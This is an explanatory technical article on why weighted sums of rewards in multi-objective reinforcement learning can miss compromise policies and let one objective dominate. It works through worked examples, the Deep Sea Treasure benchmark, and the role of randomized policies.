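# Why a weighted sum of rewards lets one objective take over a reinforcement learning agent

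## What does it mean to add several rewards into one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the standard theory, the reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. But many tasks have several objectives. The operators of a dam want electricity, water for irrigation and no floods, and a company that trains a language model may want answers that are correct, short and safe. The usual solution is to give each objective its own reward, multiply each reward by a fixed weight, and add the results into one number, called a weighted sum. This method, known as linear scalarization, is easy to use and works with existing algorithms, but it can let one objective take over the agent's behaviour at the expense of the others.

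### The standard problem with one reward

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a randomized policy picks at random according to set probabilities. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The states are readings of joint angles and velocities, the actions are motor voltages, and the arm receives a reward of +1 for each object it places. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the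 next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model is the policy.

The agent's goal is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the successive rewards, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward more the later it arrives. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the total stays finite. Chance enters through the environment and, if the policy is randomized, through the policy too. The same policy can therefore produce different returns on different runs, and the theory compares policies by their expected return, the average over all possible runs. This average obeys the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Most standard algorithms rest on that equation,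 and the equation in turn rests on the return being a sum.

The textbook chapter also states the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal can be described as maximizing the expected total of a single number. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the hypothesis allows for tasks with several objectives but implies that they can always be converted into ordinary single-objective tasks. The conversion needs a rule that turns several values into one number and an ordinary decision process whose expected return equals that number. The second requirement is hard to meet for many rules, but a weighted sum meets it automatically, as the algebra below shows.

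People often make this conversion without mentioning it. To make the robot arm move smoothly, the textbook suggests adding a small negative reward for jerkiness at every step. The result is a weighted sum of two objectives, with the size of the penalty as the weight, but the chapter treats it as a single reward.

### Reward vectors, value vectors and a small example

To keep the objectives separate, we replace the single reward with a reward vector, a list with one number for each objective, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each objective then has its own return, and each policy has a value vector, the list of its expected returns. With a single reward and a fixed starting state, we can rank any two policies, but value vectors don't always give us a ranking. For example, if one policy has value (1, 0) and another has value (0, 1), each is better on one objective, and the model doesn't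 specify which is better overall.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. It has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. Whatever the agent does, both states are equally likely to come next, so an action affects only the immediate reward. The objectives are called A and B here, and 0 and 1 in the paper. In the first state, one action earns (1, 5), meaning 1 for A and 5 for B, and the other earns (5, 1). In the second state, the actions earn (10, 1) and (5, 2).

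Take any deterministic policy. Let r be the reward vector it earns in the first state and q the one it earns in the second, and let V and W be its value vectors from those two states. The Bellman equation gives

V = r + 0.5M and W = q + 0.5M,

where M = (V + W)/2 is the average value of the next state. Averaging the two equations gives M = (r + q)/2 + 0.5M, hence M = r + q. Putting this back into the equation for V gives

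V = 1.5r + 0.5q.

The coefficients show how much discounted weight each state receives. An agent that starts in the first state collects r immediately. All later steps together have a discounted weight of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, split equally between the two states.

Two choices in each of two states make four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Reward in the first state | Reward in the second state | Value vector from the first state |
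|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) |
| P2 | (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) |
| P3 | (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) |
| P4 | (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) |

P1 favours B in both states, and P3 favours A in both. P2 favours B in the first state and A in the second, while P4 does the reverse. Their trade-offs are very different because P4 gives up 5 units of A to gain 1 unit of B in the second state, and P2 does not.

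These numbers are for an agent that starts in the first state. If it starts in the second state, the roles of r and q swap. P2 is then worth (15.5, 4) and P4 is worth (10, 3.5), so P2 is better on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues therefore warn that whether a policy is worth keeping can depend on where the agent starts. From here on, the agent always starts in the first state.

### Why the weighted sum is so popular

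Write w_A and w_B for the two weights. The weighted sum of a policy's value vector is

w_A × (expected return on A) + w_B × (expected return on B).

Roijers and colleagues assume the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every weight by the same positive number. A weight is how much one unit of an objective counts. In their example of a mine that produces several minerals, the weights are the prices per kilo and the weighted sum is the money the mine brings in.

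The attraction of the method is that multiplication by fixed weights distributes over addition. If w is the list of weights, rₖ the reward vector at step k, and w · rₖ the weighted sum of its entries, then

w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w · r₁ + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …],

where E stands for the expected value. One can weight the totals at the end or weight each reward as it arrives, and the answer is the same. An engineer can therefore replace the reward vector by one number at every step, leave the states, actions and probabilities alone, and hand the result to any standard algorithm.

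The example confirms this when A has weight 0.6 and B has weight 0.4. In the first state, the two actions earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. In the second state, they earn 6.4 and 3.8. The actions do not affect the next state, so the best policy picks the action with the larger reward in each state. That policy is P3, and its value is 1.5 × 3.4 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 8.3. Weighting P3's value vector directly gives the same result, 0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.3.

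The classical theorem that an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy also applies to the summed problem. When the reward is a single number, the value of a random choice between actions is the average of their values, which cannot exceed the highest of those values. Replacing the random choice with the best action in each state therefore never lowers the expected total reward. This is useful to engineers because deterministic policies are simpler to find, store and check.

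Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, call a weighted sum the most common and straightforward way to turn several objectives into one. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, say it is appealing because standard dynamic programming and reinforcement learning still apply, whereas a nonlinear rule breaks the additivity that the Bellman equation requires. For language models, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, describe a fixed weighted sum as the standard approach when developers train a reasoning model on correctness together with length, format or safety. The training algorithm adds up the rewards for each answer before comparing it with the model's other answers to the same prompt.

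Adding rewards loses information. Wang and colleagues observe that, with equal weights, an answer with rewards (1, 0) becomes indistinguishable from one with rewards (0, 1). The same happens in the first state of the running example, where (1, 5) and (5, 1) both come to 3. P2 and P3 differ only in what they choose there, so they tie at 7.25, although P3 gets almost twice as much reward as P2 on A and P2 gets four times as much as P3 on B.

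Engineers typically choose the weights by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a reservoir in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power and a penalty for every step on which farmers go short of water, then trains the agent, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process. The engineer sees only the policies produced by the weights they try, and may miss a much better one.

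### The Pareto front and the convex hull

To say what lies elsewhere, one needs a way of comparing policies that does not depend on weights. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. P2, at (6.5, 8), would Pareto-dominate a policy worth (6, 7). The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other available policy Pareto-dominates. If only the four deterministic policies are available, all four are on the front, because moving from any one of them to any other gains on one objective and loses on the other. (Admitting randomized policies changes this.)

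The convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. If the weights are positive, every policy in the convex hull is also on the Pareto front, because a policy that Pareto-dominates another has a higher weighted sum. But a policy can be on the Pareto front without being best for any choice of weights, in which case it is called unsupported.

We can see the difference by plotting each policy as a dot, with its return on A on the horizontal axis and its return on B on the vertical axis. P1 is at the upper left, P2 is a little lower and to the right, and P3 is far down at the lower right. Lines from P1 to P2 and from P2 to P3 form an edge that bulges away from the origin, and these three policies form the convex hull. P4 lies below that edge. At a return of 10 on A, the line from P2 to P3 is at 4.5 on B, while P4 is only at 2.5, so no choice of weights makes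 P4 the best policy.

In ordinary geometry, the convex hull of a set of dots is the whole shape that a rubber band around them would enclose. Here that shape is a parallelogram with the four dots, including P4, as its corners. The literature on multiple objectives uses the name only for the upper right part of the outline, where the best policies for positive weights are. The full shape contains the value vectors of all policies, including randomized ones, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that this holds in general. The achievable returns always form a convex polytope, the counterpart of a polygon for any number of objectives, and deterministic policies reach all its corners.

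### Three separate effects

These definitions let us distinguish three effects of weighted sums that are easily confused. The first is that a weighted sum can rule out some trade-offs. P4 is on the Pareto front of the deterministic policies, but no choice of weights will produce it. P4 is a poor compromise that nobody need miss, but a weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that somebody wants. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who prefers a site with some of both minerals, to please different clients, although a site with only one mineral is worth more at any set of prices.

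The agent's behaviour also jumps as the weights change. With weight 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, the best policy is P2, which returns 6.5 on A and 8 on B. With the weights swapped, the best policy is P3, which returns 12.5 on A and 2 on B. No deterministic policy with returns between these two is best at any weights in between, so the agent's return on B falls from 8 to 2 in a single step. Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer who wants twice the power output cannot count on getting it by doubling the reward for power.

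The remaining effect, crowding out, comes from the size of the rewards. Suppose someone records A in smaller units, making each of its rewards a hundred times larger, but leaves the weights at 0.4 and 0.6. P2 now scores 264.8 and P3 scores 501.2. The agent switches to P3 although nobody has changed their mind about what A is worth relative to B. For language model training, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a common challenge for methods that combine several rewards: keeping any one of them from taking over the gradient, the signal that updates the model.

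These problems have different causes, so they need different fixes. Dividing A's weight by a hundred exactly undoes the change of units and restores P2, but no adjustment of the weights will produce P4.

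## Which policies can a weighted sum select?

In the running example, no positive weights make P4 the best policy. The same is true of any deterministic policy in a dent of the Pareto front. This limit exists because the weighted sum is linear, so it remains even if the agent learns perfectly.

### Why a dent is out of reach

Return to the plot with one dot for each policy, and let x be the return on A and y the return on B. Fix two positive weights. All points with the same weighted sum c lie on the line

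w_A x + w_B y = c.

The slope of this line is −w_A/w_B. It does not depend on c, so different values of c give parallel lines, and a larger c gives a line further up and to the right. The policies with the highest weighted sum are the dots on the furthest line in that direction that still touches at least one dot. Changing the ratio of the weights changes the slope, but the line stays straight.

Now take a policy D in a dent, which means that D lies below the straight line between two other policies, X and Y. Let M be the point on that line directly above D. M equals D on A and beats it on B, so M has a higher weighted sum than D. Because M lies between X and Y, it is also an average of the two,

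M = tX + (1 − t)Y,

for some t between 0 and 1. If w is the list of weights, the weighted sums average in the same way:

w · M = t(w · X) + (1 − t)(w · Y).

An average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so either X or Y has a weighted sum at least as high as M's, and therefore higher than D's. Which one beats D can depend on the weights, but at least one always does. The proof does not require any available policy to have M's value.

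For P4, the two other policies are P2 and P3, and M is (10, 4.5), which is 5/12 of P2 plus 7/12 of P3. We can also check the result directly. Let u be the weight on A, so that B has weight 1 − u. The weighted sums are then

P2: 8 − 1.5u

P3: 2 + 10.5u

P4: 2.5 + 7.5u.

P4 beats P2 only if u is above 11/18, or about 0.61, and it beats P3 only if u is below 1/6. No u satisfies both conditions, so no u selects P4, even though it is on the Pareto front of the four deterministic policies. P4 is closest to the best score at u = 0.5, where it scores 6.25 while P2 and P3 both score 7.25.

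Changing the units doesn't let positive weights select P4. Recording A in smaller units stretches the picture horizontally, but straight lines stay straight, so P4 stays below the line from P2 to P3. Negative weights can select P4 because it is a corner of the full parallelogram, but both weights have to be negative, which rewards the agent for doing badly on both objectives.

A weighted sum can select any policy outside the dents. If there are finitely many policies and no average of them Pareto-dominates a given one, then some positive weights make that policy the best or tie it for best. This follows from a standard theorem about convex sets. This result and the proof above show that the convex hull consists of exactly the policies that no such average Pareto-dominates.

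With three objectives, the lines become planes, and M may have to average three policies instead of two. In *The Operable Pareto Front*, Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove the limit for any number of objectives. They apply their work to a fleet of drones that carry computing equipment, where the drones use more energy to shorten users' waiting times. They argue that dents are a real concern in this problem, partly because some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a drone serves a user in a given time slot.

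The limit applies to deterministic policies. If randomness is acceptable, an agent can get around it by sometimes following P2 and sometimes P3, so that its average rewards fall on the line between those of the two policies.

### Why the weights favour extremes over compromises

A weighted sum never selects P4. Starting from P1, the agent can gain more of A in two ways. Changing its action in the first state gains 6 units of A and loses 6 units of B. Changing its action in the second state gains 2.5 units of A and loses only 0.5 units of B. P4 includes only the first-state change, and P2 includes only the second-state change. The second-state change gives up less B for each unit of A, so any weights that make the first-state change worthwhile also make the second-state change worthwhile. The agent then makes both changes and ends up at P3.

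The same reasoning applies to any dent in the front. Where the front bulges outwards, the agent loses little B for the first gains in A and more for later ones, so at some weights the weighted sum is highest partway along. In a dent, the agent loses the most B for the first gains in A and less for later ones. If the weights justify moving into the dent, they also justify going all the way to the other side. A weighted sum therefore selects the policies at the edges of a dent and skips the compromises inside it.

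This can conflict with what someone wants, as it does for the mine owner imagined by Roijers and colleagues. Suppose that the two single-mineral sites yield (10, 0) and (0, 10) tonnes and the mixed site yields (4, 4). If the first mineral has price u per tonne and the second has price 1 − u, the sites earn 10u, 10 − 10u and 4. The better of the two single-mineral sites earns at least 5 at any prices, so the mixed site is never the best choice. If the mixed site yielded (6, 6) instead, it would earn 6 and be the best choice whenever u is between 0.4 and 0.6. In this example, a mixed site with equal yields of both minerals is the best choice at some prices only if it yields more than 5 tonnes of each, half of what a single-mineral site yields.

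An owner who only wants to earn as much money as possible at the going prices is right to ignore the site that yields (4, 4). But this owner prefers the mixed site for the sake of the clients, and no choice of weights can express that preference. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the owner is using a nonlinear rule, whether or not the owner has written it down.

### The Deep Sea Treasure test

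Researchers in general optimization knew about this limit before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. Papers on reinforcement learning often cite a 1997 article by Das and Dennis on the drawbacks of weighted sums. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, showed that the limit also affects reinforcement learning. They argued that a learning system should produce a set of policies that approximates the whole Pareto front, and they built three test problems with known fronts, which let researchers count the policies a method misses. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, credit the 2008 paper with showing that weighted sums cannot find deterministic policies in dents in the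 front.

The best-known test of this kind is Deep Sea Treasure. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) sets out its rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a 10 by 11 grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. It has two objectives, time and treasure. Every step earns −1 on time, and reaching a treasure earns its value and ends the episode. The submarine can enter only 60 of the cells, so a table covering every move in every cell has just 240 entries. In a problem this small, it is relatively easy to tell whether a policy is missing because the weighted sum cannot select it or because the agent learned badly.

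The original map has ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are further from the start. Their values vary between publications, and the table below uses those in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013). The step counts match the discounted returns and the overall score for the full front in a later study of the same map, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025). The last column compares each treasure with the one nearest the start. For example, the treasure worth 8 offers 7 more units of treasure for 7 more steps, or 1 per step.

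| Treasure | Steps to reach it | Extra treasure per extra step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 9 | 1.88 |
| 24 | 13 | 1.92 |
| 50 | 14 | 3.77 |
| 74 | 17 | 4.56 |
| 124 | 19 | 6.83 |

Without discounting, the shortest routes to the ten treasures are all on the Pareto front, because every treasure that is worth more also takes longer to reach. To see which ones a weighted sum can select, suppose that the weights make one step cost as much as p units of treasure. The net gain from going to a deeper treasure instead of the nearest one is

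(extra treasure per extra step − p) × (number of extra steps).

If this is positive for any treasure, it is largest for the treasure worth 124, which has both the highest number in the last column and the most extra steps. So the submarine goes to either the nearest treasure or the deepest one, and no weights make it choose any of the eight in between. It goes to the deepest when p is below 6.83, which means treasure has a weight above about 0.13 and time has the rest.

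This conclusion also holds with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deepest treasure is worth 124 × 0.9¹⁸ = 18.6 at the start, and the 19 steps to reach it give a time return of −8.65. The nearest treasure still gives 1 on treasure and −1 on time. The other eight treasures remain below the line between these two, but the weight on treasure at which the submarine changes its choice rises to about 0.30.

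So if researchers try weights on treasure of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the submarine should go to the nearest treasure at the first four weights and to the deepest at the other seven.

### What the learning agents found

Van Moffaert and colleagues ran this experiment with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state and improves the estimates by trial and error. They used a discount factor of 0.9 and 11 weight settings, and repeated the training 50 times. The agents with a weighted sum found two of the ten policies. Seven of the settings always led to one policy and the remaining four always led to the second, as the calculation predicts. The agents therefore learned well, and they missed the other eight policies because of the weighted sum.

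They also tested the nonlinear Chebyshev rule, which scores an action by its largest weighted distance from an ideal point. With the same settings, it found eight of the ten policies.

Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison with newer software and added Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of value vectors for each action and discards those that another vector Pareto-dominates, so it needs no weights. They trained each method for 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. The weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule each had 11 weight settings. Of the ten policies that Shah and Jeewa count as optimal, the weighted sum found 2, the Chebyshev rule found 3 and Pareto Q-learning found 9. The weighted sum's two policies were again the nearest treasure and the deepest one.

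These misses have different causes. The weighted sum missed eight policies because no weights could select them, so neither more training nor a finer grid of weights would have helped. Shah and Jeewa also noticed that the agents found some policies during training and later lost them, and they suspect a bias towards certain regions. With the weighted sum, agents that learn successfully should lose some policies this way, because a treasure in the middle is never the best choice under the sum. An agent that reaches one early has to abandon it as its estimates improve.

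Van Moffaert and colleagues' agents had found most of the policies that Shah and Jeewa's Chebyshev agents missed, so the rule can select those policies. The two studies may have reached different totals, eight policies and three, partly because they counted differently. Van Moffaert and colleagues report six different policies for a single weight setting. An agent that follows fixed estimates always takes the same route on this map, so their count must include policies from different times or runs. Shah and Jeewa counted the policies that their 11 agents held at each test.

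Noise in an agent's estimates may also matter. Ding and colleagues explain that a small error can cause only a small loss in a weighted sum, but may cause a very large one under a nonlinear rule. In their example with a sharp threshold rule, an error of 0.5 in one estimate makes the agent pick an action worth −94 over one worth 5.

Pareto Q-learning seems to have found every Pareto-optimal policy. The one policy it left out has a discounted return of 6.78 on treasure and −7.46 on time, which corresponds to the treasure worth 24. The treasure worth 16 is four steps closer, and a policy that goes there has a discounted return of 6.89 on treasure and −6.13 on time. That policy is better on both objectives, so the missing one is not on the Pareto front when the discount factor is 0.9. The list of ten optimal policies is correct only without discounting.

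The same calculation may explain why the Chebyshev agents in the earlier study by Van Moffaert and colleagues went to the treasure worth 24 in only 0.001% of cases. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the treasure worth 16 Pareto-dominates the one worth 24. Van Moffaert and colleagues attributed the result to the spacing of the weights, because the treasure worth 50 is only one step further, but a finer grid of weights would not have changed the dominance.

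### How much the limit matters in other tasks

A method can score well without offering any compromises between the objectives. Both studies score a method by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the policies it finds and a fixed reference point. In Shah and Jeewa's study, the weighted sum found only two policies but scored 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97%. Van Moffaert and colleagues used undiscounted returns and a closer reference point, and the same two policies scored 762. The full front in the table would score 1,155 by that measure, so the weighted sum reached only 66%.

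Deep Sea Treasure is also an extreme case, because its whole front is one large dent. Van Moffaert and colleagues tried a second task whose front has both bulges and dents. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the objectives are to use little time, few accelerations and few reversals. The front contains 470 policies. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum found 25 policies and the Chebyshev rule found 38, not counting any that were Pareto-dominated by another policy from the same method. The weighted sum's policies were in the bulging parts of the front, as the theorem requires. But the theorem doesn't explain all the missing policies. An agent with a weighted sum ends up with one policy per setting, so 64 settings could produce at most 64 of the 470 policies. And for many of the settings, the car did not get out of the valley within the 500 steps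 allowed.

In another of Shah and Jeewa's tests, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule. The agent moves through four rooms and collects three kinds of objects, each a separate objective. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum found 12 policies and the Chebyshev rule found 9, according to the results table (the text gives 14 and 11). Nobody knows the true front for this task, so these counts cannot show how many policies either rule missed or why. Pareto Q-learning could not find it because the task has too many combinations of states and actions for its tables.

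Even Deep Sea Treasure doesn't always reveal the limit. MO-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test problems, now uses a different map by default. According to its *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, this map is convex, meaning that its front bulges outwards, and users have to ask for the original map. A weighted sum could do well on the default map and still miss every compromise on the original.

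## Do randomized policies bring back the missing trade-offs?

The proof that no weights select P4 compares it with the point (10, 4.5) on the line between P2 and P3. No deterministic policy in the example has that value, but a randomized policy can. Allowing randomized policies makes the set of achievable value vectors convex, and P4 is no longer on the Pareto front. This is a serious objection to the limit on weighted sums, because they may miss no useful policies if they miss only those that some randomized policy Pareto-dominates.

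### Mixture policies

A mixture policy picks one of several policies by chance at the start and then follows it for the whole run. Its value vector is the average of the value vectors of its ingredients, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent follows P3 with probability 0.75 and P2 otherwise, its value vector is

0.75 × (12.5, 2) + 0.25 × (6.5, 8) = (11, 3.5).

P4 is worth (10, 2.5), so the mixture beats it by 1 on both objectives. Choosing P3 with any probability between 7/12 and 11/12 gives a mixture that Pareto-dominates P4.

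Mixtures also fill in the large concave region of the Pareto front in Deep Sea Treasure. Without discounting, the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps to reach. A submarine that goes to the deepest treasure with probability 13/18 and to the nearest one otherwise also takes an average of 14 steps, but it collects an average of 89.8 units of treasure. Mixtures of the nearest-treasure and deepest-treasure policies Pareto-dominate all eight policies in between.

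Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, mixing neighbouring policies on the convex hull produces every trade-off on the Pareto front of randomized policies. The policies have to be neighbours because a mixture of P1 and P3 that returns 6.5 on A returns only about 6.6 on B, while P2 returns 8 on B. In the running example, P1, P2, P3 and the mixtures of neighbouring pairs make up the whole front. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the convex hull is enough for someone who wants a set of policies to choose from, unless their rule may be nonlinear and they accept only deterministic policies. In that case, they need the full Pareto front.

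### Alternating instead of tossing a coin

An agent can sometimes fill a dent without using chance. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). The example has one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state has to repeat the same action forever, so there are three such policies. None of them Pareto-dominates another, but the one that repeats (1, 1) is in a dent.

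Now suppose the agent alternates between the first two actions, starting with (3, 0). With discount factor γ, it earns

3 + 3γ² + 3γ⁴ + … = 3/(1 − γ²)

on the first objective and γ times as much, 3γ/(1 − γ²), on the second. Repeating (1, 1) earns 1/(1 − γ) on each. Alternating always earns more on the first objective. It earns more on the second if

3γ/(1 − γ²) > 1/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5. With γ = 0.9, alternating is worth about (15.8, 14.2) and repeating (1, 1) is worth (10, 10).

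Other schedules work at lower discount factors. An agent that takes (3, 0) once and then (0, 3) forever Pareto-dominates the (1, 1) policy for any γ from 1/3 to 2/3. Below 1/3, no fixed schedule does, because the rewards for whichever objective comes second are discounted too heavily. A mixture that chooses between the first two policies with equal probability dominates at every discount factor, because its expected return on each objective is 1.5/(1 − γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ) for the (1, 1) policy.

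### Why the set of value vectors is convex

An agent that alternates has to remember what it did last, and an agent with a mixture policy has to remember which policy it picked. Lu and colleagues, whose two-state problem is the running example, show that memory is unnecessary. They prove in Proposition 3 that policies that depend only on the current state, but may choose actions at random, have value vectors that form a convex set from any fixed starting state. This means that if two value vectors are achievable, so is every point on the straight line between them. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.

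Lu and colleagues write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set has an irregular shape. Feinberg and Shwartz had already proved in 1995 that it is convex if policies may also change over time. For policies without memory, one of the two proofs by Lu and colleagues uses a result of Kallenberg's from 1983 about occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure lists the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each action in each state. The argument has four steps:

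1. A policy's value vector is the sum of all the reward vectors, each multiplied by its share of time, divided by 1 − γ. Averaging the shares of two policies therefore averages their value vectors.
2. The shares have to balance. The time spent in a state must match the probability of starting there plus the discounted probability of arriving from elsewhere. These conditions are linear equations, so if two lists of shares satisfy them, their average does too.
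3. Every list that satisfies the conditions belongs to some policy without memory. To find it, look at one state at a time and pick each action with a probability proportional to its share in that state.
4. So we can average the lists of any two policies and read off a single policy whose value vector is the average of theirs.

In the running example, the agent spends 75% of its discounted time in the first state. P2 spends all of that time on the action that earns (1, 5), and P3 on the action that earns (5, 1). Averaging their time shares, with weight 0.75 on P3, gives 18.75% for the (1, 5) action and 56.25% for the (5, 1) action. The resulting policy therefore picks (5, 1) with probability 56.25/75 = 0.75 each time it is in the first state. In the second state it always picks (10, 1), as P2 and P3 do. Its value is (11, 3.5), the same as the mixture's.

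The probability stays at 0.75 because actions in this example do not affect the next state. In other problems, it can differ between states. If the first policy spends three times as much discounted time in a state as the second, an equal mixture of the two corresponds to a policy that picks the first policy's action there 75% of the time.

By Proposition 4, any policy that is best for some positive weights is on the Pareto front. Conversely, every policy on the front is best, or tied for best, for some weights that are not all zero and never negative. The second statement fails when only deterministic policies are available, as P4 shows. It holds for a convex set because one can draw a straight line through any point on the set's edge without cutting through the set. At a Pareto-optimal point, the slope of that line gives the weights.

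The link to linear equations also holds for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Mifrani and Noll (2025) show in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* that the Pareto-optimal policies in such tasks correspond to the Pareto-optimal solutions of a linear program with several objectives.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to finding Pareto-optimal policies is the algorithms, which favour deterministic policies and are numerically unstable, rather than the weighted sum. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) cite this conclusion in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* as their reason for using a weighted sum. They argue that solving the summed problem for every choice of weights gives the whole Pareto-optimal set.

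### Why the sum does not pick the mixture

Proposition 4 allows ties, and a mixture of X and Y can have the highest weighted sum at some weights only if X and Y both tie with it. The mixture's weighted sum is an average of theirs. Neither can score higher than the mixture, because the mixture is best, so neither can score lower either, since the other would have to score higher to make up the average.

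With equal weights, P2, P3 and all their mixtures, including the one worth (11, 3.5), have the same weighted sum. The two actions in the first state also tie, so training on that sum doesn't favor a probability of 0.75 for the action that earns (5, 1) over a probability of 0, 0.2 or 1. Changing the weights doesn't help, because at nearly all other weights a single deterministic policy has the highest weighted sum.

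Lu and colleagues acknowledge that even with exactly the right weights, an algorithm would return a random policy from the tied set, and that policy's value vector may not be the one the user wanted. To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness to the rewards, so the agent no longer maximizes the original weighted sum.

So the argument by Shu and colleagues needs a qualification. Solving the summed problem for every choice of weights gives the whole Pareto-optimal set only if the solution includes all the tied policies. Their method produces one policy for each choice of weights, and in a problem like the running example, such a method could miss every mixture. Their robots also have continuous states and actions, which the proof by Lu and colleagues does not cover.

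A user who wants (11, 3.5) can still get it with weighted sums by training P2 with one set of weights and P3 with another, and then choosing how often to use each. The weights don't determine the mixing probability, so the user needs some other basis for choosing 0.75, such as a requirement that the return on B be at least 3.5 on average. If randomized policies are acceptable and only averages matter, then, weighted sums can produce all the policies the user needs to mix.

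### Averages and single runs

A mixture of P2 and P3 balances the objectives on average, but not necessarily in each run. The submarine that collects 89.8 units of treasure on average returns from each dive with either 1 unit after 1 step or 124 units after 19 steps. If it had enough air for only 14 steps, it would run out on 72% of its dives, while a submarine that always went to the treasure worth 50 would never run out.

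Whether this matters depends on what the user cares about. Let u be the user's utility function, a rule that turns a list of returns into one number for how good it is, and let R be the list of returns from a single run. There are two ways to judge a policy:

- The utility of the expected return, u(E[R]), averages the returns over many runs and then applies the rule. The literature calls this the scalarized expected return, or SER.
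- The expected utility of the return, E[u(R)], applies the rule to each run and then averages the results. The literature calls this the expected scalarized return, or ESR.

Hayes and colleagues note that the two criteria lead to the same policies when u is a weighted sum, because it makes no difference whether one weights or averages first. With a nonlinear rule, they can disagree completely. Take White's example with a discount factor of 0.9, and let u be the smaller of the two returns, so that the user cares about whichever objective does worse:

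| Policy | Expected returns | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take (1, 1) | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (15.8, 14.2) | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Toss a coin once, then repeat (3, 0) or (0, 3) for ever | (15, 15) | 15 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step to pick (3, 0) or (0, 3) | (15, 15) | 15 | about 12.2 |

The two coin-tossing policies have the highest utility of the expected return. Alternating has the highest expected utility, while tossing the coin once has the lowest of the four because, in each run, one objective gets no reward.

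The last two policies have the same value vector, so Proposition 3 treats them as equivalent. But tossing the coin at every step yields some reward on both objectives in almost every run, while tossing it once never does. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues explain in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* that the expected utility penalizes policies that favour different objectives in different runs.

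By this criterion, someone can reasonably prefer P4 to the mixture that Pareto-dominates it. P4 earns 5 units of A at every step, so its return on A is exactly 10 in every run. P2 earns only 1 unit of A at the first step, and its return on A reaches 10 in only one run out of nine. The mixture follows P2 a quarter of the time, so it falls short of 10 in 2/9 of runs, even though its average return on A is 11. P3 never falls short of 10, but its return on B is only 2, while P4 averages 2.5. So for a user who needs at least 10 on A every time and otherwise wants as much B as possible, P4 is better than the other three policies and any mixture of the four.

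An agent that keeps track of its rewards can do better still. It can follow P4 until it first reaches the second state, take the action that earns (10, 1) there, and follow P1 from then on. Its return on A never falls below 10, and its average return on B rises to 2.83. Chouaki and colleagues therefore have their agent choose actions based on both the current state and the rewards collected so far.

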